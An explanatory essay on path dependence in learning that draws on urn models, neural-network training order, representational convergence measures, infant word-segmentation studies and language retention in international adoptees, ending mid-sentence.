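# Path dependence in concept learning and what it means for convergence

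## What it means for learning to depend on its path

A learning process is path-dependent when the learner's final state depends on the order of its experience, not only on its content. Suppose two students work through the same hundred problems, one from the front of the book and one from the back. If they end up with different ideas about the subject, the order caused the difference. Path dependence matters most for learners that build new concepts from the ones they already have, or use those concepts as guides, which psychologists call bootstrapping. Someone who has misunderstood multiplication will carry the mistake into powers, at least until something corrects it. Researchers have looked for such effects in infants, in adults and in artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training changes a little at a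 time.

The term "path dependence" comes from economics. W. Brian Arthur and Paul David used it to explain how a technology such as the QWERTY keyboard could become dominant through small early advantages and then remain so. Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, complain that later writers often used it to mean only that the past influences the future. That definition is too loose for the study of learning, where several other things can be mistaken for path dependence.

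What a learner learns can depend on the data itself, whatever the order. A child who hears Finnish learns Finnish, and no reordering of the sentences would have produced Japanese. Learning can also depend on the starting state. A network's weights usually begin at random values, and two networks that see identical examples in an identical order can still differ because those values differed. Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which an early result persists despite later evidence that would otherwise have produced a different one. Often, though, an early difference washes out, meaning that it disappears after enough shared later experience.

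### What four urns do with the same draws

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, separates these cases with a family of toy models. One is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw moves the share of red from one half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 50 of them red, drawing a red ball moves the share only from 50% to about 50.5%. Early draws therefore cause nearly all the change, and the share settles. From this start, it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, as Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller (2024), in *Path Dependence*, simulated runs of 200 draws and found that the leading colour ended with about 75% of the balls on average. They also point out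 that an urn which starts with many balls keeps its initial shares, so the outcome depends on the starting state and hardly at all on the draws.

Suppose the rule is changed so that each drawn ball goes back with an extra ball of the opposite colour. The majority colour then tends to lose share. If both urns have reached 60 red and 40 blue, the expected share of red in the Pólya urn stays at 60% however long the drawing continues. In the opposite-colour urn it falls to 52.5% after another 100 draws and to 50.1% after 900 in total, and in the long run the share tends to one half whatever happened at the start. Page distinguishes outcome dependence, where the past affects what happens next, from equilibrium dependence, where it also affects the long run. The opposite-colour urn has only outcome dependence.

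Very little correction is enough to bring an urn to an even split in the long run. In Pemantle's example, an urn adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, and the share of each colour still tends to one half. *Friedman vs. Pólya* (2025) extends this to an urn that follows the pure Pólya rule on almost every draw and only occasionally, however rarely, uses a rule that adds some balls of the opposite colour. These theorems concern unlimited time, and a learner with a finite life can stop long before the correction has taken full effect.

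There is a catch in using the Pólya urn as the standard picture of path dependence, and Page is emphatic about it: the order of the draws is irrelevant. Three reds and a blue leave four red balls and two blue ones in whatever sequence they came. Page calls this "phat" dependence (an anagram of "path"), meaning that the set of past events matters and their order does not. For order to matter, the rule has to weigh a draw by when it came. One of Page's urns adds one ball after the first draw, two after the second, then four, then eight, so late draws weigh most. Another, the Burden of History process, keeps adding balls to match old draws, so that the first draw ends up accounting for about half of everything added. The same four draws then give:

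| Rule | Share of red after red, red, red, blue | Share of red after blue, red, red, red | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same colour (Pólya) | 67% | 67% | Settles, anywhere from 0 to 100% |
| Add the opposite colour | 33% | 33% | Tends to 50% |
| Double the addition each time | 47% | 88% | Does not settle |
| Burden of History | 88% | 47% | Settles, mostly according to the first few draws |

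Only the last two rows show path dependence in the sense that matters here. The Pólya row is closer to a learner whose early luck changes what data it gets later, like a child who enjoys one book about dinosaurs and asks for ten more. Page also has an urn for pure lock-in. Balls go back unchanged until one colour comes up three times in a row, then someone removes the other colour, so later draws make no difference.

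Page uses the ergodic theorem to explain when early history has a lasting effect. Under the theorem, a process has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts if it has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. Early history can have a lasting effect only if one of these conditions fails. The rules may change, there may be too many states to explore in any reasonable time, or some states may become unreachable. All three are possible in a brain or a large network.

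### A learner for whom order is irrelevant

Probability theory supplies a benchmark. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis h and multiplies it by the likelihood of each observation, that is, the probability of that observation if h were true. When the observations are independent of one another given the hypothesis, the updated (posterior) probability after two of them is

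P(h | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(h) · P(x₁ | h) · P(x₂ | h)

and the two likelihoods can swap places without changing the product. Say a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, with even odds between the two. After two heads and a tail the likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.128, so the biased coin has a probability of 50.6%, and it has that probability wherever in the sequence the tail fell. The Pólya urn turns out to be this kind of learner in disguise. After r red and b blue draws its share of red is (1 + r)/(2 + r + b), which is exactly what a Bayesian would estimate for an unknown proportion after starting with no preference among the possible values.

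The benchmark of order-invariance has limits. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) attributes order-invariance to a special circumstance, that neither experiment makes the other's information obsolete. If the world changes between observations, a sensible learner gives the recent ones more weight, and the resulting order effect is not a mistake. Order can also matter when evidence is uncertain. Jeffrey's rule handles evidence that only shifts the probability of a proposition to a new value. Under this rule, a report that sets the probability to 0.8 followed by one that sets it to 0.3 leaves it at 0.3, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.8. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) notes that the rule is not in general order-invariant, unlike ordinary Bayesian updating.

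### Where order effects come from

When observations are independent and the world is stable, then, an order effect suggests that the learner is departing from ideal inference. The cause may be limited search, since a person who holds a single hypothesis and only ever patches it may never reach a better one far from the starting point. It may also be limited attention, since a cue that already works can stop people from noticing a second. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn that found both primacy effects (too much weight on early evidence) and recency effects (too much on late evidence) in human judgement.

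For neural networks the source is easier to write down. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures error, by moving the weights a small step η against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A step on task A changes the point at which the learner then computes the gradient for task B. If the loss is curved, the gradient there is different. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the resulting gap between the two orders:

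(weights after A then B) − (weights after B then A) ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here g is a task's gradient at the start and H its curvature (the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives). For example, suppose a single weight w starts at 0, A's loss is ½(w − 1)², B's loss is (3/2)(w + 1)², and η is 0.1. One step on A and then one on B takes the weight to 0.1 and then −0.23. In the opposite order, it goes to −0.3 and then −0.17. The first result minus the second is −0.06, which matches the formula's value of 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3) = −0.06.

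This gap need not last. If training keeps alternating between the two tasks with shrinking steps, the weight ends at −0.5, the bottom of the combined loss, whichever task came first. But a real network's loss surface has many valleys, and a small displacement can decide which one the weights end up in. Sweeney's experiments on language models suggest that the simple local picture quickly becomes less accurate. With a small refinement, the formula predicted which of two orders would leave the lower loss on a target task in over 98% of cases after one step on each source. After 20 steps on each, it was right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those tests changed only 1–2% of the weights, all in the final layer.

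In practice, reordering the same examples can have an effect larger than the scale of η². Many training methods keep a running record of recent gradients, and *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) shows that this record raises the effect to the scale of η.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, so later data affects them less. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained standard deep networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network. In the terms of the ergodic theorem, the rules changed during training. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found a much smaller loss when tasks changed gradually,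 so part of the loss comes from abrupt switches, which are common in experiments on order.

### Systematic and chaotic path dependence

Path dependence can be systematic or chaotic. It is systematic when a given training order has the same effect each time, and chaotic when any small disturbance changes the result of training in an unpredictable direction.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) gives a clear case of order affecting learning systematically. LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock face, using the same examples in several orders. The networks that generalised represented the numbers with waves, and the order of the examples determined the waves' basic frequency. Each run also had a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as its starting weights. The frequency stayed the same for every seed LeDoux tried.

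Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied the chaotic kind in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on identical data in an identical order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change later on was not. Since the order never varied, this shows sensitivity to the state of the weights, not directly to data order. But reordering the data also disturbs the weights, and the researchers checked that networks unstable under these small changes were also unstable under ordinary training noise, which includes random example order.

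A teacher or an engineer can exploit systematic path dependence by choosing a curriculum, a deliberate order of training examples. Chaotic path dependence cannot be used this way, and it can be mistaken for systematic path dependence. Two networks trained on different orders will probably differ, but so will two networks trained on the same order from slightly different starting points. Only repeated runs of each order can distinguish systematic from chaotic effects.

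### A clean test

The cleanest experiment gives learners the same starting state and the same total experience, varies only the order, and ends with a common final phase before measurement. Differences between the learners then can't be due to their starting states or the total data they received. The common final phase controls for recency, because a learner that has just spent a week on task B will look like a B specialist for a while, whether or not the order has a lasting effect. It also gives early differences time to fade. If they survive a long final phase with plenty of contrary evidence, it is reasonable to call them locked in.

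Few studies manage all of this. Researchers cannot copy an infant, so experiments on people rely on random assignment to make groups alike on average. In studies of children whose early input was missing or different, the total experience usually differs along with its order. The term "path dependence" also has more than one meaning. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an online essay about machine learning, defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. Those details include seeds and settings as well as order, so evidence for path dependence in the essay's sense may not be evidence that order matters.

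### Three ways for learners to end up alike

Whether two learners have converged depends on what one compares. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a learner produces for an input, and a feature is a property of the input that a learner computes or encodes, such as colour. Convergence can mean any of the following.

- **Behavioural convergence:** the learners give the same outputs, or reach the same accuracy where researchers measured only that.
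- **Informational convergence:** the same facts can be read out of both representations, whatever their form.
- **Representational convergence:** the learners arrange inputs in the same way internally, up to rotation and scale.

Behaviour is the weakest evidence of the three, because two networks can sort red objects from blue ones equally well even if one of them has discarded all information about shape.

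The usual tool for the informational level is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, record a layer's activity for many inputs, and train a simple classifier to predict some fact from that activity. High accuracy on new inputs means the layer encodes the fact in a form that a simple classifier can read. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because the layer may encode it in a form the classifier cannot use. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) fitted such a classifier to every layer of an overly deep image network and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

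The same paper introduced the standard measure for the representational level, centered kernel alignment or CKA. Run n inputs through both networks and write the activity of one layer as a table X, with a row per input and a column per unit, and that of the other network as Y. Subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect the measure lists how similar each network makes every pair of inputs and compares the two lists. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between them, from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching it in one direction does not.

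That last property separates the informational level from the representational one. Suppose two networks represent the same four objects, a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. One network encodes colour as ±10 and shape as ±1, and the other swaps these scales. A linear probe recovers colour and shape perfectly from either network, but the networks' CKA is 0.02 because one groups the objects by colour and the other by shape.

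As a basic check of CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random starts and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for an older measure that ignores stretching. Layers with a high CKA score can still differ, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. In the layer just before the output, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class of image they had learned to distinguish.

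These distinctions matter for the popular claim that capable learners converge on shared abstractions, which are summaries that keep what is relevant elsewhere and drop the rest. The argument is that the world determines which summaries work, so the route to them should hardly matter. The mildest version of the claim is behavioural: good learners will come to give the same answers. The theory of natural latents is about when one learner's concepts can be translated into another's, which places it at the informational level. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that separately trained models come to represent things alike, concerns the representational level. A single experiment on the order of learning can support one version of the claim and contradict another. The colour-and-shape networks, for example, would fully support the informational version but be a counterexample to the representational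 one.

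## Infants and adults finding words in continuous speech

Fluent speech arrives at three or four syllables a second without reliable pauses between words, so infants have to work out where one word ends and the next begins. Psychologists call this segmentation, the division of a continuous input into units. Infants do something similar in vision when they divide a scene into objects. One-word utterances give them little help with speech. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, note that infants rarely hear such utterances, and that an infant who heard a long one could not tell whether it was one word or several.

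Segmentation is a good place to look for path dependence because infants use the words they have already found to find more. From a few known words, an infant can learn how long words tend to be and what kind of syllable they start with. If the first words are unrepresentative, later ones should be harder to find.

### Finding words by counting syllables

An infant who knows no words at all can still use transitional probability, which measures how well one syllable predicts the next:

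TP(X → Y) = (times Y follows X) / (times X occurs)

Take this stream of 24 syllables:

bi-da-ku-pa-do-ti-go-la-bu-bi-da-ku-go-la-bu-pa-do-ti-bi-da-ku-pa-do-ti

The syllable *bi* occurs three times and *da* follows it every time, so the transitional probability is 1. *Ku* also occurs three times, but *pa* follows it twice and *go* once, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. A learner who puts a boundary wherever the probability drops will divide the stream into *bidaku*, *padoti* and *golabu*. Similarly, in the English phrase "pretty baby", *pre* predicts *ty* better than *ty* predicts *ba*, because many different words can follow "pretty".

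Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can use this cue. They played 24 infants two minutes of synthesised speech made of four nonsense words in random order, with no pauses or changes of stress. Transitional probabilities were 1 within words and 0.33 between them. The researchers then played one item at a time from one side of the room, repeating it for as long as the infant looked towards a light there. Infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in new orders, so they could tell the two apart.

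To do this, the infants only had to remember which syllables had come together. In a harder test, another 24 infants heard words and part-words, sequences that span a word boundary, such as *kupado* in the stream above. The infants had already heard both, but they still listened longer to the part-words (7.60 seconds against 6.77).

The words had also occurred more often than the part-words, and infants might simply have noticed that. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) ruled out this explanation in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* by making some words more common than others. Suppose two common words occur 70 times each, one follows the other half the time, and a rare word occurs 35 times. The sequence across the boundary between the common words then occurs exactly as often as the rare word. But the transitional probability is 0.5 across the boundary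 and 1 inside the rare word. Infants could still tell the words from the part-words.

The basic result has held up across ages and languages. *Statistical Learning Across Development* (Krogh, Vlach and Johnson, 2013) reviews a study in which sleeping newborns' brains responded differently to the first and last syllables of such words. It also covers a study in which American 8-month-olds picked out likely syllable pairs after two minutes of real Italian. *Testing the limits of statistical learning for word segmentation* (Johnson and Tyler, 2010) reports the effect in Dutch infants of 5.5 and 8 months.

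It is much less clear that infants start on real speech this way. Johnson and Tyler's infants succeeded when all four words had two syllables. When two words had two syllables and two had three, neither age group showed any sign of finding them, although the transitional probabilities were just as informative. Real languages mix word lengths. Krogh and colleagues describe 7-month-olds who did find words of mixed length when the speaker used the exaggerated melody that adults use with babies. Endress (2020) concludes that statistical learning may be only one of several ways infants form units, and that researchers have yet to separate its contribution from the others.

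### How the first words help with later ones

A familiar word in the middle of a sentence shows listeners where the word before it ends and the next one begins. Marimon, Berdasco-Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Statistical and Acoustic Cues for Speech Segmentation*, report that French 8-month-olds in an earlier study failed to find words of mixed length, as the Dutch infants had, but succeeded when the stream included *maman* ("mummy"). In *Lexical Knowledge Boosts Statistically-Driven Speech Segmentation*, adults also extracted the remaining nonsense words more easily when one had been replaced with the real word "tomorrow".

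Infants can also use the words they know to learn a rule about how words sound. Thiessen and Erickson (2013), in *Discovering Words in Fluent Speech*, give the example of an infant who knows *baby*, *diaper* and *shoe*. These words share no sounds, but each begins with a stressed syllable, as most English content words do. An infant who notices this can treat a stressed syllable as the start of a word. This sometimes leads to mistakes, and at 7.5 months, infants who hear "guitar is" tend to pick out "taris". The rule does not hold in every language, so infants presumably have to learn it, and to do so they must already know some words. On Thiessen and Erickson's account, infants find those words by using transitional probabilities.

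The account predicts that infants will use statistics before stress, and infants learning English seem to follow that order. When the two cues conflict in a speech stream, 7-month-olds rely on the statistics and 9-month-olds on the stress.

Thiessen and Erickson tried to bring about the change in the laboratory by playing 5-month-olds a stream of two-syllable words such as *dapu* and *dobi*. In one version the stress fell on the second syllable, so a listener who went by stress would hear the part-word *pudo* as a word. Infants with no preparation followed the statistics, listening longer to the part-words than to the true words whether the stress fell on the first syllable (8.25 seconds against 6.90) or the second (8.39 against 7.16). Other 5-month-olds first heard about two minutes of separate words, all stressed on the first syllable. When the stream had stress on the second syllable,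 these infants showed the reverse preference, listening longer to the true words (7.55 seconds) than to the part-words (6.65). This suggests that *pudo* had become the familiar unit and *dapu* the unfamiliar one. Two minutes of earlier experience therefore seem to have changed where infants divided an identical stream.

Each group had only ten infants, and the conclusion assumes that infants listen longer to what is new to them. In some experiments they listen longer to what is familiar. If the list of words had changed whether the infants preferred new or familiar items, the looking times would be harder to interpret. However, a general switch would not easily explain why infants who heard the other version still preferred part-words.

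Not all infants go from statistics to stress. According to Marimon and colleagues, German infants already rely on stress at 6 months and only later begin to treat transitional probabilities as an alternative. French has no word stress of the English kind. In their own experiment, French infants of 6 to 7 months followed the statistics over a conflicting pattern of loud and soft syllables, but French adults followed the loudness. Children learning any of these languages normally come to understand fluent speech, so evidently they can learn the cues in more than one order. However, this is not a clean test of order because the languages differ.

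### Under a minute of two- or three-syllable words

Word length is a simpler property than stress, and it varies between languages. On a standard checklist of early vocabulary, Spanish words average 2.7 syllables and English words 1.7. In *All words are not created equal*, Lew-Williams and Saffran (2011) asked whether very brief exposure to words of one length would affect how infants search for new words.

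They tested 96 infants aged 9 to 10 months, all from English-only homes, and randomly assigned 24 to each of four groups. Each infant first heard a list of 30 nonsense words separated by short pauses. Half heard two-syllable words for 33 seconds, and the rest heard three-syllable words for 40 seconds. The infants then heard two to three minutes of continuous speech made from four new words, either all two syllables long or all three. The word lengths in the list and the stream matched for two of the four groups. Finally, the infants heard words and part-words that had occurred equally often in the stream.

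| Word length in the list and the stream | Looking time for words | Looking time for part-words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (48 infants) | 8.73 s | 7.69 s | 1.04 s |
| Mismatched (48 infants) | 7.03 s | 7.05 s | −0.02 s |

Infants in the matched groups could tell words from part-words, but those in the mismatched groups showed no sign of doing so. The length of the words did not matter by itself, so the three-syllable streams were not simply harder.

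Lew-Williams and Saffran suggest two mechanisms. The infants may have actively searched the stream for units of the length they had just heard, and failed to find them. Or, without any deliberate search, they may have picked up a rhythm of twos or threes from the list, which helped them group syllables when it matched the word boundaries and hindered them when it didn't. The experiment can't distinguish between these mechanisms, but either would make earlier words affect which later words an infant can find.

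The claim depends on the interaction, which is the difference between the two differences in the table. Its p-value is .033, meaning that if the list had no effect, a result at least this extreme would turn up about one time in thirty. The published statistics give an interaction of 1.06 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.0 seconds, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Even if the true effect equaled the estimate, an identical experiment would give a significant result only a little more than half the time.

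The exclusions add to the uncertainty, because Lew-Williams and Saffran left out 40 infants, nearly three in ten of those they tested, including 29 for fussiness. They had expected a high rate because the session was long. The paper does not report exclusions by group, which would matter if a mismatch between list and stream had made infants fussier. The mismatched groups also looked for less time overall. They may have been less interested in everything they heard by then, which would leave less room for any preference to show.

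Other experiments make the finding more plausible. Thiessen and Erickson's study has the same basic design, but with stress in place of length. Lew-Williams and Saffran also describe an earlier experiment in which infants heard words that all followed a particular sound pattern, and afterwards could find new words only if they fitted it. Johnson and Tyler's result also supports the finding, because it suggests that a regular word length itself helps considerably. These studies test related effects, but none repeats the switch from two syllables to three or the reverse.

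The word-length experiment is also limited as evidence of path dependence because it did not vary the order of the material. The infants in the mismatched groups heard a different list from those in the matched groups. An experiment on order would need another group that heard the stream first and the list afterwards. Lew-Williams and Saffran found that earlier experience affects how infants interpret later experience, which is a mechanism by which order could matter. This effect is compatible with sensible inference, since someone who has heard 30 three-syllable words in a row has good reason to expect another.

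The infants were tested right after two or three minutes of speech and not again later, so it is unknown whether the mismatched groups would have caught up after ten minutes or by the next day. Lew-Williams and Saffran don't think infants have fixed expectations about word length. They write that infants outside the laboratory adjust gradually to the language they hear.

Earlier learning can also help. Aslin and Saffran describe infants who generalised a pattern in a difficult setting only after hearing a related pattern in an easy one. But Finn and Hudson Kam (2008), in *The curse of knowledge*, found that adults' knowledge of their first language can interfere with their use of transitional probabilities. English speakers, for instance, had trouble picking out words that broke the rules for how English words are formed.

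### Two artificial languages, one after the other

Experiments on adults come closer to testing whether order matters. Gebhart, Aslin and Newport (2009), in *Changing Structures in Midstream*, played people about five minutes of one artificial language and then, with no pause, about five minutes of another in the same voice. Each language had 16 three-syllable words, and half the syllables in one language also occurred in the other. Listeners could learn either language from its own transitional probabilities. But across the two languages combined, these probabilities were no lower at word boundaries than inside words, so a listener who pooled the two would lose the cue.

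People learned the first language but did not score reliably above chance on the second, which is a primacy effect. Changing the pitch at the switch did not remove the effect, but telling people that there would be two languages and pausing for 30 seconds between them did. Tripling the time spent on the second language also removed it.

Bulgarelli and Weiss (2016), in *Anchors Aweigh*, repeated the experiment with the same languages, but tested people after every minute. About half of their 69 participants heard the languages in one order and the rest in the other. On each test, people chose the real word from each of eight pairs, so guessing would average 4. They averaged 6.12 on the first language and 5.00 on the second, which was clearly lower but still clearly above chance. Bulgarelli and Weiss think the earlier experiment missed this because it had fewer participants. If they are right,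 hearing one language first made the second harder to learn but did not prevent people from learning it.

The minute-by-minute tests also showed how fast people learned. Bulgarelli and Weiss counted a score of 7 or 8 as mastery, because people who reached it usually kept doing well. Of the 69 participants, 52 mastered the first language, on average within two minutes, but still had to listen for the full five minutes. Only 20 of the 52 (38%) went on to master the second.

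In the next experiment, each person moved to the second language as soon as they had mastered the first. This time 33 of 47 people (70%) mastered both. Afterwards they still scored above chance on the first language, so they had not overwritten it. Bulgarelli and Weiss conclude that much of the primacy effect comes from overlearning, or continued exposure to something already learned.

These percentages leave out everyone who failed to master the first language. In the second experiment, that was 24 of 71 people, whose sessions ended at that point. As a share of all participants, those who mastered both languages rose from 29% to 46%, a smaller but still considerable improvement. The standard of mastery is also fairly lenient, since someone who guessed throughout would have about a one in six chance of scoring 7 or 8 on at least one of five tests. But both experiments used the same standard,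 so lucky guesses alone are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

### Why the first language has an advantage

Gebhart and colleagues suggested that people assume the source of what they hear has not changed, which researchers call a stationarity bias. This assumption is usually reasonable, since a new accent or an odd word is seldom the start of a new language. But it leads listeners to treat the new syllable patterns as noise and adjust too little. This explains why an announcement helps, and why a change of pitch helps little, because the same language can come from a different speaker.

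The assumption that there is only one language cannot be the whole explanation. A listener who made this assumption and gave every syllable equal weight would end up with the combined transitional probabilities, in which the word boundaries are lost, and would do equally badly on both languages in either order. For the listener to do better on the first language, something has to make them adjust less as time goes on.

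Bulgarelli and Weiss propose that people pay less attention once they have learned a language, so they are listening less carefully when the language changes. On this account, announcements and pauses restore their attention. If the change comes as soon as people master the first language, they should still be paying attention, and an announcement should add little. A third experiment fit this prediction. With a change of pitch, an announcement, or both together with a pause, between 51% and 62% of those who mastered the first language also mastered the second, which was no better than the 70% without any cue.

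In a brain-imaging study that Bulgarelli and Weiss cite, the people whose brains were least active while they learned the first language tended to show the largest primacy effect, which also fits the idea that they found it easy and stopped trying. But none of these experiments measured attention over the course of the stream. People who are switched as soon as they master the first language also hear less of it, so they have less evidence to outweigh. A listener who paid full attention throughout but grew steadily more confident that there was only one language might also do better after an early switch.

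Zinszer and Weiss (2013), in *When to Hold and When to Fold*, varied the schedule instead. They used the same languages, with 15 to 20 people in each group and no announcement. In the table, language A was presented first and language B second.

| Minutes of each language, in order | Correct on A | Correct on B |
|---|---|---|
| A 5.5, B 5.5 | 75% | 58%* |
| A 2.75, B 2.75, A 2.75, B 2.75 | 67% | 60%* |
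| A 5.5, B 2.75, A 2.75, B 2.75 | 70% | 69% |
| A 5.5, B 2.75, A 2.75 | 73% | 55%* |
| A 5.5, B 5.5, A 2.75 | 60%* | 63% |

*Not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing.

The third row is the most interesting because people did as well on B as on A, even though they had the same long start on A as those in the first row and the same total time on B. The only additions were an extra spell of A and two more switches. Zinszer and Weiss conclude that people detect a second language by noticing changes, and that the long first spell of A had not permanently kept them from learning B. People in the last row also scored above chance on B. The only addition to the original schedule was more A, so they must have learned something about B during the original schedule.

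This second argument is weaker than it looks. The scores for B were 58% in the first row and 63% in the last. Only one of these is reliably above chance, but with 17 people in each group, the difference between them could easily be random variation. Likewise, the primacy effect faded in the second row mostly because people did worse on A, not because they did much better on B. The third row is better evidence because scores for B rose by 11 percentage points, although that comparison is also between small groups.

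Both explanations fit the third row. Each switch might revive a listener's attention, and it might also be evidence that there are two languages, especially when the old patterns return and fit again. But more switching does not always help. Zinszer and Weiss describe an earlier study in which two other incompatible languages alternated every two minutes for 24 minutes. People learned neither language when both were in the same voice, but learned both when each had its own voice. The studies used different languages and different numbers of switches, and it is not known which difference caused the different results.

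Infants do not clearly show the adult pattern. Bulgarelli, Benitez and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Learning of Multiple Structures by 8-Month-Old Infants*, played 8-month-olds 90 seconds of each of two small languages. Infants who heard only one language could tell its words from non-words (6.85 seconds for words against 7.91 for non-words). Those who heard both showed no reliable learning of either, and a five-second pause with a change of pitch did not help them learn the second.

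We would expect this if infants combined the two sets of statistics, or if 90 seconds of something else made them forget. It is not strong evidence that they learned nothing. Without the pause, infants who heard both languages still showed a difference in the same direction as those who heard one, about 0.6 seconds for the first language and 0.5 for the second, and groups of 24 could easily miss a real effect of that size. But the results show no sign of an advantage for the first language. That makes sense if primacy comes from overlearning, since 90 seconds may give an infant little time to overlearn anything.

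Experience may also affect how readily infants look for a second pattern. Bulgarelli and colleagues describe a study in which 7-month-olds learned that one sequence predicted a picture on one side of a screen. When a new sequence began to predict a picture on the other side, infants from bilingual homes learned to look there and infants from monolingual homes did not. The families were not random samples from one population, so something other than language may have contributed. If bilingual experience is the cause, early input can teach a learner to expect patterns to change as well as to continue.

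### Lock-in or delay

The adult experiments are a better test of path dependence than the word-length experiment. Bulgarelli and Weiss's participants all heard the same two languages for the same amount of time, in random order. Because of the order, they ended up knowing whichever language they heard first better than the other.

The first language's effect on learning the second looks like a delay rather than lock-in. Five minutes of the second language would have been enough if people had heard it first. After the first language, five minutes left them with partial knowledge, and fifteen were enough for Gebhart and colleagues' participants to learn it. A one-sentence warning or a well-timed switch could shorten the delay without any extra exposure.

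None of these experiments ended with a long phase common to both orders, so nobody showed that the difference between the orders disappeared completely. Gebhart and colleagues showed that people could score above chance on both languages, but not that the two orders led to the same result. The tests also measured only behaviour. If two people both pick *dakube* as a word, one might have stored it whole while the other might only know which syllables tend to go together.

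We don't yet know whether infants given more time would discover that words could be longer or shorter than the ones on the list. Lew-Williams and Saffran's mismatched groups had at most three minutes and 18 seconds to do so. Bulgarelli and Weiss see a parallel between their results and the difficulties of people who learn a second language late in life, whose first language may be resistant to change. But a few minutes of nonsense words are very little experience compared with years of a real language, and a habit that people can overcome with ten more minutes in a laboratory might be harder to overcome after a childhood. Children whose language changed completely when they were adopted into another country offer a test on that longer scale.

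## Children whose early input was replaced or delayed

When a Dutch family adopts a baby from Korea, the language around the child changes within days and rarely changes back. By adulthood the adoptee has heard Dutch for decades, so early differences have had far longer to fade than in a ten-minute laboratory session. Eye surgery for children born blind is another natural experiment, in which the early input was missing rather than different.

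### How infants tune to the sounds of a language

Young infants can tell apart many speech sounds that their own language does not distinguish. *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention* (Choi, Broersma and Cutler, 2017) puts the end of this stage at between six and ten months, after which infants, like adults, distinguish foreign sounds less well than native ones. Psychologists call this change perceptual tuning.

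The Korean words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" can differ only in their first consonant. Dutch has one voiceless sound where Korean has these three. The Korean sounds differ in the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate and in the pitch at which the next vowel begins. In the speech an infant in Seoul hears, these values fall into three clusters. One theory is that infants keep track of such clusters and come to attend to the differences between them. An infant in Amsterdam does not hear these clusters and has no reason to attend to those differences.

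*Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) describes infants learning sounds and words side by side as they tune to their language. Knowing which sounds contrast helps an infant isolate words, and knowing words helps the infant work out which sounds contrast. An infant who has learned to ignore a difference between sounds may therefore build a vocabulary that ignores it too, so this is a plausible place to look for lock-in.

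### Looking for traces of a lost language

Early evidence suggested that a new language could completely replace the old one. Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, tested eight adults born in Korea who had joined French families at age three or older. They spoke fluent French and remembered no Korean. On tests of Korean, such as picking out Korean sentences from among sentences in other languages, they did no better than French people with no exposure to it. Brain scans taken while they listened to Korean also showed no sign that they remembered it. A later study of Korean adoptees in France found no advantage in telling Korean speech sounds apart.

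Studies of Chinese adoptees reached a different conclusion. In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern, or tone, can change one word into another. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of girls as they distinguished Chinese tones. According to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences*, the 48 girls, aged 9 to 17, were adoptees, French speakers with no Chinese, or speakers of both languages. The adoptees had left China at an average age of 12.8 months and had heard no Chinese for an average of 12.6 years. Tones activated the left side of the brain in the adoptees and the bilinguals, but the right side in the girls who had only ever known French. The left side does most language processing, so the adoptees' brains seemed still to process tone as part of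 language.

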